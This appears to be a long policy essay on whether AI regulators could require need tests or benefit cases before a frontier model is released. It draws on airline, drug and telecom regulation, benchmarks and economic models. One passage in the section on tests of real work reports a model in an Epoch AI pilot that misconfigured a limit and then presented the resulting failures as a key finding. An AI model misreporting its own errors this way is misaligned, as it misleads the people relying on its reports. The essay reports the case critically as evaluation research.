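A few airlines flew only within a single state, outside the Civil Aeronautics Board's authority. GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, published in 1977, used their experience to estimate what the trunk airlines could have charged. Actual fares from 1969 to 1974 were 22 to 52 percent higher than the estimates. Passengers could have saved $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year, though they would have had to accept fuller planes and fewer flights on some routes. Defenders of the board objected that the cheaper airlines flew busy local routes and had no duty to serve small towns. The board also controlled fares, so the high prices cannot be attributed to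 the need test alone.

As with hospitals, protection did not bring large profits. Trunk airlines could not undercut one another, so they competed by flying more often. Many flights were half empty, and much of what passengers overpaid went on the unused seats. Ascik reports profit margins of 3 to 4 percent and the lowest return on investment among the 30 biggest industries.

By 1977 the Civil Aeronautics Board itself had concluded that its form of regulation no longer served the public. Congress deregulated the airlines the following year and later closed the board. Capture can therefore be reversed, but in this case the reversal came forty years after regulation began.

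### Who could afford a benefit case?

A frontier developer could easily pay for the paperwork. A British nuclear applicant may spend up to £750,000, or about $1 million, on justification. The FRONTIER Act would apply to a developer once its AI spending reached $10 billion, and $1 million is 0.01 percent of that. For a start-up with $20 million, it would be 5 percent of the money available. A size threshold like the one in that bill would exempt the start-up until it became a serious competitor.

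Evidence would be a bigger obstacle for newcomers. The most convincing evidence that a model helps people is data from people who use it. A company with hundreds of millions of customers can measure how much time its last model saved them and argue that the next one will save more, while a newcomer has only test scores and forecasts. If the regulator insisted on results from real users, only companies that already had users could pass.

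Delay would also hurt a newcomer more than an established company. A leading model may be ahead for only a few months, so an objection that added five months, as in Kentucky, could make an application pointless. An established company could keep selling its existing product while it waited for its own approvals.

### Does the first model to market win?

Because a need test counts only what a product adds, the order in which companies apply matters. Take the invented coding models again, and suppose that nothing similar is on sale yet. Company A applies first with the model that completes 80 of 100 jobs, and it passes with $980 million of benefit and $370 million of harm. Company B then applies with the model that completes 82, and it fails because it adds only $20 million of benefit and $30 million of harm. If B had applied first, its model would have passed with $1,000 million of benefit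 and $400 million of harm, and A's would have failed because it added nothing. In either order, only the first company to apply can sell its model.

The regulator could count competition as a benefit. Suppose A charges five million customers $50 a month, and B's arrival would push the price down to $30. Customers would save $1.2 billion a year, far more than the $10 million by which B's application fell short. But most of that saving would come out of A's revenue, so an economist who weighs companies' and customers' gains equally would not count it as a net benefit to society. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether to count lower prices, and leaving them out will favour the first company.

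An established company could also manipulate the comparator, as hospitals can by keeping machines idle. If it knew a rival was about to apply, it could release a modest upgrade a week earlier, or get a model approved and leave it unused. Airlines left many certificates unused. In 1976, they provided no service in 124 of the 500 biggest non-stop markets for which the board had issued certificates.

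The same comparator would make it harder for A to release its own small improvements, much as certificate-of-need laws stop hospitals from expanding. People who fear a race between AI developers might welcome both effects. However, a need test would determine which companies survive based on when they arrived, regardless of how careful they were.

### What have AI companies lobbied for?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Critics suspected that he wanted to keep out competitors. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. By then OpenAI had asked the White House to protect developers from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government.

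Companies and their executives have also put money into elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards, and later that year circulated its own bill in Congress.

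None of these efforts sought a need test. That is some evidence against the simplest version of capture theory, in which leading companies ask for barriers. A need test would restrict their next models too, and they may expect to lose more from that than they would gain from fewer rivals. But a company can oppose a law and still use it against competitors once it passes. Certificate-of-need laws restrict hospitals' own expansion, yet hospital associations in North Carolina and Tennessee have campaigned to keep them.

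### Wheeler's warning about licences

Tom Wheeler opposes AI licences because of what he saw as chair of the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, which oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he recalls that officials expected broadcasters to provide diverse voices and fair coverage in return for their licences. The industry gradually got these duties weakened or removed but kept its protection from competitors. Licence holders used their economic power to gain political power, which they used to protect themselves. Wheeler would instead have a new agency enforce standards of behaviour on every AI provider, large or small.

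Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, but their interests are not all the same. Microsoft's president had called for licensing, and Meta was giving away models that licensing might have restricted.

Radio licences are scarce because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place. Wheeler's comparison is weaker for an AI safety test, because a government could license every developer that passed. It is much stronger for a need test, which creates scarcity by design, since each approval makes the next one harder to get.

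Supporters of licensing can reply that a licence would exclude hardly anyone, because few companies can build frontier models anyway. They are right that the cost of computing is already a high barrier. Wheeler quoted a leaked Google memo claiming that one person with a "beefy laptop" could now do work that once took a major research organisation, but the memo was about experimenting with freely available models, and nobody trains a frontier model on a laptop. Exclusion is still harmful, though, because losing one competitor matters more in a market of five than in a market of 500.

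### Could better rules prevent capture?

The most obvious remedy is to bar objections from competitors, but only six of the 38 states that Courtemanche and Garuccio examined do so. Slivinski and Mitchell report that three of the six, New York, New Jersey and Louisiana, still get informal opposition because their officials have wide discretion. They say Michigan, another of the six, limits competitors' influence with detailed criteria. The analysis that found a 51 percent approval rate in Virginia found 77 percent in Michigan. That difference is encouraging but could have many other causes.

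A complete ban would also lose useful information. OpenAI's engineers might be the first to notice that Anthropic had compared its new model with an outdated rival, or vice versa. A regulator could accept such evidence in writing and publish it, but give competitors no right to demand a hearing, delay a decision or appeal against an approval. It could also test existing models itself, so that it did not depend on their makers for the comparison.

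Even if no one objects, officials can refuse a product because it duplicates an existing one. The Senate's 1977 airline bill, which Ascik describes, would have addressed this by making applicants show only that a new route was consistent with public convenience and necessity, not required by them. Taking revenue from another airline would not in itself have counted against an applicant. An AI law could similarly forbid the regulator from treating a competitor's lost sales as a harm.

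The bill would also have let qualifying airlines enter one new route a year without a need test. An equivalent AI rule would let each developer release one model a year after passing only a safety test. A newcomer could then enter the market whatever its rivals were selling, and the need test would apply only to further releases. But the public would have to accept the added risk of every developer's annual model, even if the model wasn't needed.

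## Can the benefits of a general-purpose model be shown before release?

Before release, a developer can show that a general-purpose model does particular jobs better than competing models, but not how much it will benefit society in total, because users have yet to discover many of its uses and its lead over other models may last only a few months. The evidence is strongest for a single use by a known group, such as nurses writing up their notes, and weaker for claims about broader groups, such as all biologists or everyone.

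### Why a model is harder to judge than a drug

A company testing a blood pressure drug knows what the drug is for, who will take it and what to measure. It can give half of its volunteers the new drug and half the standard treatment, then compare the two groups' blood pressure and number of strokes. Doctors may later find new uses for the drug, but the company does not have to predict them to get its first approval.

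A general-purpose model has no such first use. Under risk management standards, developers should state what a system is for, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. They also found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Without that list, a developer cannot weigh the benefits of a model against its misuses, even if it has a complete list of good uses.

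The same ability can also be used to help or to harm. The research group Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, on repairs to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model identified the flaws from the repairs and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. An engineer needs much the same skill to check whether a repair fixes a flaw.

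### The Collingridge dilemma

Undiscovered uses are one form of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects become clear only once it is hard to change. The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He did not think better forecasting would solve it, and he advised choosing options that people can reverse if they turn out badly.

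The severity of the dilemma for AI depends on how a developer deploys the model. A model that runs on its developer's computers can be easy to withdraw, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed, at least until hospitals and firms depend on it. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Some effects also take longer to appear than others. Users may find a new use within weeks, while a change in what junior programmers learn could take a decade to notice.

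### Old ciphers and new cryptography

In 1809 Napoleon had a coded letter sent to one of his generals. Nobody had deciphered the surviving copy until Carter Church, an engineer, did it in six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking, according to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said people had used AI to crack most of them since mid-September.

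OpenAI could have guessed that its model would be good at breaking codes, but it could hardly have guessed that an engineer would spend several evenings on a letter historians had ignored. A regulator could easily have measured the ability by running the model on Tomokiyo's public list, but somebody would first have had to think of doing so. The benefit was also modest, and Church himself said historians have more important problems to solve. The episode shows that a benefit case will leave things out, but not that the omissions are large.

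Codebreaking can do harm when the codes are still in use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and were withholding their methods.

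Whether such a discovery helps or harms depends on who makes it first and on what defenders can do next. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued after the July results that there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work. The world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers, so people could still test the replacements before relying on them. The December weaknesses do not affect the new US standards, and both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027. If the same weaknesses had emerged before anyone had designed a replacement, defenders would have had nothing to switch to.

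The companies got this benefit without releasing the models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A developer could therefore cite the discovery as a benefit of using a model internally, but not of offering it to the public. Even the case for internal use would have been weak before the discovery, because the developer could only have promised to look for one.

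### What benchmarks establish

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark results are the easiest evidence to produce before release, and they show that a model can do those tasks under the test's conditions. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes. An office that gives GPT-6 Astra similar work can reasonably expect better results in less time than from its predecessor.

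A single overall score can hide which users gain. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. In software engineering, Fable leads by 167 to 164. On this evidence, Astra offered an improvement over Fable to mathematicians but not to programmers.

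Whoever chooses a benchmark's tasks also decides whose needs count. The research firm SemiAnalysis built *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology. It left out government, real estate and insurance because it expects AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from elsewhere. That choice makes sense for investors, but a regulator concerned with need might start with rural hospitals and town halls, where there is less revenue to be made.

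Benchmarks also vary in quality. Epoch AI reviewed eight in October 2026. It verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to assess the other four (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Tests on real work

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. Evaluators count how often an agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. Marketing AI Institute's *New Benchmark Shows AI Agents Perform Poorly When Automating Real Jobs* reports that the projects represented more than 6,000 hours of human work worth over $140,000, and that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of them at the launch in October 2025. By mid-2026 the best agent had reached 4.17 percent, according to HCAMag's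 *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

This is better evidence of benefit than an exam score, because someone once paid for each of these results, but it does not show that a model can do a freelancer's whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Real clients sometimes change their minds partway through a job or ask for something other than what they need.

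In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying, which would have left a manager who missed the mistake worse off than with no report.

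*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with these newer models. The two roughly tied on the Capabilities Index, but on the work tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Neither fully met the employee standard on any task. A regulator relying on the index would have concluded that whichever model applied second added nothing.

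But the Epoch tasks come from one small research organisation whose own staff did the grading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) gives a different ranking, with GPT-6.2 Astra first, though it reports that the model is weak at software engineering. These results can all be correct because each applies to the kind of work tested, and somebody still has to decide how much of each kind the country needs.

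### Trials, surveys and early users

A controlled trial can show whether people do better with a model than without it. In 2025 METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI, recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software they already knew well. For each task, METR chose at random whether they could use AI. They took 19 percent longer when they could. Before the trial they expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

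The models in that trial are long obsolete, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The gap between the programmers' beliefs about their speed and their measured times is still a reason to distrust any benefit case built on users' impressions. METR also had trouble repeating the experiment, reporting in February 2026 that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which left it with an unrepresentative group of volunteers and tasks. Their reluctance is some evidence of benefit, though people can also be reluctant to give up tools that slow them down.

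Surveys can estimate the dollar value of uses that have no market price. In August 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI had been worth $97 billion to American consumers in 2024. They asked people how much they would accept to give it up for a month. Users wanted about $98 on average, and multiplying that by 12 months and roughly 82 million users gives the total.

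This figure suits a benefit test on the whole technology. For a need test on one model, researchers would have to ask how much money people would accept to give up that model and use the next best one. If the answer were $3 a month, the same 82 million users would gain about $3 billion a year from the new model, or 3 percent of the headline figure. The amounts are likely to be small for everyday use, because Fable 5.2 will "not be appreciably better" than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. People also cannot price a model they have never used, so the researchers would have to let some of them try it first.

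A limited release gives developers a chance to show a model's benefits before general release. Developers already limit releases for safety reasons. For example, OpenAI said it would initially limit GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The benefits that early users report can be substantial. Anthropic reports that in prerelease testing, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

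These results show that the models can do such things, but not how often. A regulator would need to know how many problems the testers tried, how many attempts failed, and how well the previous model did on the same problems. Early testers are also unusually skilled and keen. A staged release could gather better data if the developer logged every attempt, including abandoned ones.

### How to calculate the added benefit

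The Remote Labor Index figures, together with some invented costs, can illustrate how an analyst would calculate a new model's added benefit over a comparator. Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $600 for a project. She can instead let an AI agent try first, which costs $20 for the attempt and $60 for her time checking the result. If the result is bad, she hires the freelancer after all. When the agent succeeds with probability *s*, she saves on average

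600*s* − 80 dollars.

The agent is worth trying only if it succeeds more than 13.3 percent of the time. Fable 5.2 succeeds 41.3 percent of the time, so she saves an average of $168 per project.

| Comparator | Success rate | Saving with the comparator | Added saving with Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | None, so she hires the freelancer | $168 |
| Best agent, mid-2026 | 4.17% | None, so she hires the freelancer | $168 |
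| Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | About 21% | $46 | $122 |

The early agents were worth nothing to this client, so a rise from 2.5 to 4.17 percent would not have helped her, while a rise of the same size above the threshold would have saved her another $10. Benefits therefore do not grow in proportion to scores, and an analyst has to know what users do when the model fails. If the client can't recognise a bad result, the formula overstates her saving, because some failures will reach her customers.

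Lower prices also count as a benefit. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens. According to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for version 5.1. A job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $16 instead of $20. But part of that saving may not have required a new model, since Anthropic could have cut the price of the old one.

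### A comparator that keeps moving

By 23 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the Capabilities Index with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had announced in early September. On 11 November, Bogaart and colleagues reported a new record of 174 for Fable 5.2. A developer that began preparing its benefit case against GPT-6 Astra in September would have had to restart it twice before winter.

Rapid replacement also shortens the period over which the new model adds benefit or harm. The hypothetical coding model from earlier adds $20 million of benefit and $30 million of harm a year. If a rival would match it after three months anyway, it adds $5 million of benefit and $7.5 million of harm, so it still fails the need test by the same ratio. The ratio changes when some of the harm is permanent. If criminals use the model during those three months to steal the records of every patient in a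 hospital, the patients remain exposed after the rival model is released.

The developer also doesn't know when the rival will arrive, since competitors keep their plans secret. The regulator could fix the comparator on the day of the application, so that the developer would know what it had to beat, but it would then sometimes approve a model that had become redundant during the review. Price comparisons would go out of date even faster. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology.

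### The temptation to exaggerate

OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra highlighted a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the foundation that runs the test recorded 99.9 percent with an adapter for the provider's own system and 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard setup. Both results are real, and which one matters depends on the setup users will have. The article also notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of tasks from 44 occupations.

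A developer can make an ordinary model look impressive by choosing which results to report, even if every number is accurate. If a new model is exactly as good as its rival, and luck decides which scores higher on each of 20 benchmarks, the new model will win about ten, and the developer can publish only those. Drug regulators reduced a similar problem by making companies register their trials in advance. An AI regulator could likewise make developers name their tests before running them, and add some secret tasks of its own so that nobody could train a model on the answers.

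Some claims are easy to check no matter who makes them. Anyone who reads French can judge whether a decoded letter from Napoleon's army makes sense. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Green, 2026) explains that the attack on HAWK was also easy to verify, because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered secret keys. The attack on AES was a subtler gain in speed. Computer-checked proofs can help with such results, but an expert may still have to confirm that the theorem proved is the one intended. A claim that a model makes office workers more productive is harder to check than either attack.

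### Benefits that arrive years later

The largest promised benefits, such as new medicines, may take a decade to reach anyone. Suppose a developer says its model could discover a drug worth $10 billion to society, available in ten years. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, that drug is worth $6.1 billion today. If the chance of success is one in 20, the expected value is $307 million.

That figure is still the total benefit. If next year's model would find the same drug one year later, this year's model only brings the discovery forward from year 11 to year 10. That gain is worth about $292 million if the discovery is certain and $15 million if it has a one-in-20 chance. The smaller figure is 0.15 percent of the promised $10 billion, and an official could halve or double it by changing any of the assumptions. Many people would also object to discounting lives saved as if they were money.

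When results are slow, it is hard to tell whether a benefit is delayed or absent. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* contrasted GDPval's 2025 results with an MIT Media Lab study that found measurable revenue gains in fewer than one in ten company AI projects. The rest may have been useless, or the companies may have needed longer to reorganise their work. Hong and colleagues suggest another reason for the delay. A person still has to repair a result that meets 65 percent of the requirements, so much of the economic gain may come only when models meet the full standard. Epoch AI has already handed over part of its routine chart-making for this reason.

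### Setting gains against losses

Even a well-measured benefit usually leaves some people worse off. If 100 clients like the earlier one with the $600 projects switched to Fable 5.2, and each project takes a freelancer 25 hours, the clients would save about $16,800 in total. The freelancers would lose about $24,800 in fees but get back more than 1,000 hours.

Whether society gains depends on what those hours are worth. If the freelancers find other work at $15 an hour, they recover about $15,500, and society is about $7,500 better off. If they find nothing and get no value from the free time, society is $8,000 worse off, which is what the clients spent on AI and checking. A regulator could not find out which will happen by testing the model, because it depends on the labour market.

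Economists often use the Kaldor-Hicks rule, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The first outcome passes this test. Critics usually object that the winners need not actually pay. An official could instead give more weight to losses that fall on poorer people. If a dollar lost by a freelancer counts as two dollars gained by a client, the gain of $7,500 becomes a loss of about $1,800. No technical method can settle the weight, so legislators should either set it themselves or require developers to list winners and losers separately and leave the weighing to an elected minister.

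The drafters would also have to decide whether lost work counts as harm. Ignoring a rival developer's lost sales would help prevent regulatory capture, but a rule that does so might seem to exclude freelancers' lost fees too. Legislators could distinguish the two by arguing that a company's shareholders chose to risk money on AI, while an illustrator did not. But if every lost job counted in full, a regulator would have had grounds to refuse spreadsheet software because of the jobs it replaced.

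A benefit case that counted only hours and dollars would leave out some losses. Tomokiyo was excited that AI had solved the old ciphers but had mixed feelings about how easily it did so, and a fellow codebreaker told him, "I feel useless." Few people would keep a model off the market to protect a hobby, but the same feeling would be more serious in a profession that people have trained for since they were 18.

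### One use, one group of users, or the whole model

For a specific use, a developer can often show the added benefit before general release. A hospital could randomly assign 100 nurses to use either the new note-taking tool or the existing one for six weeks, then compare the time they spent on notes and the mistakes they made. The result would apply only to that version of the model in similar hospitals, but drug trial results are about as limited.

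A developer can get good evidence of the benefits for a group of users if it knows who they are. Anthropic makes organisations apply for access to Mythos 5.2 for biomedical or cybersecurity work. If it had more suitable applicants than places, it could choose by lottery who got access first and compare their progress with that of the applicants still waiting. The comparison would be less informative about biologists who never applied. It would also have to cover ordinary work, since Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists use general models for reading papers, writing and coding.

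A developer can show only a minimum benefit for a whole model. If trials find net savings of $300 million a year in hospitals, software and freelance work, and these savings don't overlap, the total benefit is probably at least that much, even without counting undiscovered uses. A minimum isn't enough for harm, because a regulator needs to know how bad it could get, and that depends partly on undiscovered misuses. Officials applying a benefit test to a whole model would therefore be comparing a measured minimum benefit with an estimated maximum harm, and most close cases would depend on the estimate of harm.

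## What would delay or wrongful refusal cost?

Delaying a useful frontier model could cost its users billions of dollars, but the loss would be far smaller if existing models can do most of the same work. The delay is worth this cost only if somebody uses the time to remove a real danger. American regulators' delays to drugs and mobile phones were expensive, though economists dispute how expensive. They also disagree about how quickly society should adopt AI, mainly because they assume different things about how people discover its harms.

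### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can do harm by keeping a useful product off the market as well as by approving a harmful one. Delay is a temporary refusal, so people go without a useful product during a slow review even if the regulator eventually approves it.

People notice wrongful approvals because the victims often know what hurt them. Parents whose children were born with shortened limbs could name thalidomide as the cause, but a patient who dies while a useful drug is under review has probably never heard of that drug. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, head of the FDA, the American drug regulator, said he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug. Officials who expect blame for only one kind of mistake have a reason to be too cautious.

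This can change when the people who are waiting organise. In 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters, and the agency gave patients earlier access to experimental drugs. An AI developer that was refused approval would also complain loudly, as would its early testers. Some victims of an approved model, however, might never learn that it had harmed them, since a fraud victim can rarely tell which model wrote the email. The usual imbalance could therefore be weaker for AI, or reversed for small harms.

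Both mistakes can involve the same product. The physician William Wardell, who popularised the term "drug lag", estimated that the heart drug practolol could save about 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol also damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its British maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. Related drugs were later found to prevent deaths after heart attacks too, so the harm from refusing practolol depended on how soon patients could get one of those drugs instead.

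### What did stricter drug approval cost?

In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the law's effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of drugs with new active substances had fallen from about 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman predicted from the size of the drug market that close to 40 a year would have appeared without the law.

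He then used sales and prices to estimate how much patients would have gained from the missing drugs. He weighed this against the money they saved by not buying ineffective ones. He thought this saving was small, because doctors had not abandoned the drugs launched before 1962 any faster than later ones. He concluded that, overall, the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

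Critics questioned Peltzman's estimates of both the law's harms and its benefits. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too, perhaps because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. Doctors' purchases are also weak evidence that a drug works, since a doctor sees few patients with each disease and hears a lot of advertising. The FDA and outside scientists reviewed 3,443 products approved between 1938 and 1962 and judged 1,051 of them ineffective, so the law probably saved patients more money than Peltzman thought.

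Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) tried to separate the law's effect from the general decline in new drugs by comparing the United States with Britain, which had looser rules in the 1960s. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen threefold too, the stricter rules roughly doubled the cost of discovering a drug. That is a large effect, but it explains only part of the decline that Peltzman attributed to the law.

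Other economists studied the speed of review separately from the standard of proof. From 1992 the FDA used company fees to hire more reviewers and promised faster decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the benefit was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs approved in this period but later withdrawn for safety caused a loss of at most about 56,000 years. However, they calculated the benefit by converting dollars into years of life, not by counting survivors. In the same year Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data. An AI regulator could probably reduce delay safely by hiring more reviewers, but deadlines alone might make it careless.

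The right balance also depends on what happens to people who go without. Drug regulators conventionally accept a 2.5 percent chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) weighed the harm of approving ineffective drugs against the harm of rejecting effective ones and found that the best figure for pancreatic cancer was around 25 percent, because patients have so little to lose. For some milder diseases, the current standard was too lenient. If two AI models were equally dangerous, the same reasoning would support demanding less proof for one that diagnoses a fatal disease than for one that writes slightly better advertisements.

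### Late telephones

Jerry Hausman's *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997) studied two services that American regulators had delayed for roughly a decade. Hausman estimated that voicemail from local telephone companies was worth about $1.3 billion a year to consumers by 1994, and mobile phones up to about $50 billion a year. Each year of delay deprived people of such benefits, though there were fewer potential customers in the earlier years.

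Hausman estimated how sales respond to price, then extended the demand curve up to the price at which nobody would buy the service. The area under the curve and above the actual price is the customers' gain. If the demand curve is a straight line, this simplifies to

gain = revenue ÷ (2 × elasticity),

where elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. A service with $10 billion of revenue and an elasticity of 0.5 gives its customers a gain of $10 billion. If the elasticity is 1, the gain is only $5 billion. The result is sensitive because it depends on how much the keenest customers would pay, and nobody has observed sales at such high prices. Applying the value of a 1994 mobile phone to the early 1980s would also exaggerate the loss, since the first handsets were expensive and heavy.

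Even on a conservative estimate, delaying mobile phones appears to have done more harm than good, because it added almost no safety. Regulators spent much of the time deciding who could use the radio frequencies. Mobile phones were much better than the alternatives, such as finding a payphone, so people went without nearly all of their benefit during the delay.

Most new AI models improve on similar products, so the loss from refusing one is smaller, but not zero. Hausman estimated that Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a new flavour of an existing breakfast cereal, was worth about $78 million a year to Americans. The economist Timothy Bresnahan disputed the figure, arguing that national advertising could have distorted the estimate of how shoppers respond to prices. But if Hausman was even roughly right, a regulator who gave slight improvements no value would underestimate the loss from refusals.

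### Learning by waiting

Three economic models of AI adoption help explain when going slowly makes sense. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and some of the industries using it would then be unable to switch back. The longer people go without a disaster, the less likely they think one is. They learn this at the same speed no matter how many industries have switched.

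An industry should adopt the new technology when

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × L,

where μ is the current chance that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, η is the chance that the industry could not switch back, and L is the long-run loss if it could not. In their main example μ is 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and η is 50 percent, so the gain must exceed 0.5 percent of L. For the least endangered industries, this means a gain equal to a quarter of what they produce with the old technology.

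If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60. Faster improvement favours slower adoption because a more capable technology would do more damage in a disaster. Faster improvement also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less in comparison. This result holds only when the damage is large. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

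On these figures, the first industries should wait about 18 years at the lower growth rate and 9 at the higher. These long delays depend partly on the assumption that the two technologies start out equally good, so adopting the new one brings no immediate gain. A frontier model that already does useful work would be worth adopting sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation prevents misuse.

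Even in this cautious model, waiting six months would teach people very little. The estimated chance of disaster would fall from 20 percent to 19.6 percent after six months without a disaster, and to 8.4 percent after 20 years. A six-month review would therefore have to find or fix something to be worthwhile.

### Learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover harm only by using AI. The model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of noticing this during the first period equals the share of possible use that the regulator has allowed.

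Suppose full use brings one unit of benefit per period, and four units of damage if AI is harmful. Suppose also that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. A regulator who could learn nothing would allow AI only if the chance of harm, p, was below 25 percent. If use reveals the harm and the regulator can then withdraw AI, full use is worthwhile as long as

1 − 4p + 0.9 × (1 − p) > 0,

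which is true for any p below about 39 percent. The possible loss in the first period buys information, and the regulator continues only if the news is good. If withdrawal is impossible, the regulator should usually start with partial use.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period use without learning | With learning, if reversible | With learning, if irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% |
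| 28% | None | Full | 42% |
| 45% | None | None | None |

Irreversibility makes an optimistic regulator more cautious, but a mildly pessimistic one should still allow some use to learn about possible harm. If laboratory tests could reveal that harm, this reason for early use would disappear. Gans points out, however, that such tests find direct effects more easily than effects that depend on how people respond. For example, a test can measure whether a chatbot writes good essays, but not how students will study once they all have it.

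### Testing and liability

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that an unregulated market is unlikely to reduce AI's risks as much as society would want. They consider a developer that can test its product on a small group before releasing it widely. In the paper's original version, they found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough by itself. When tests are cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome, even if developers cannot pay for all the damage they cause.

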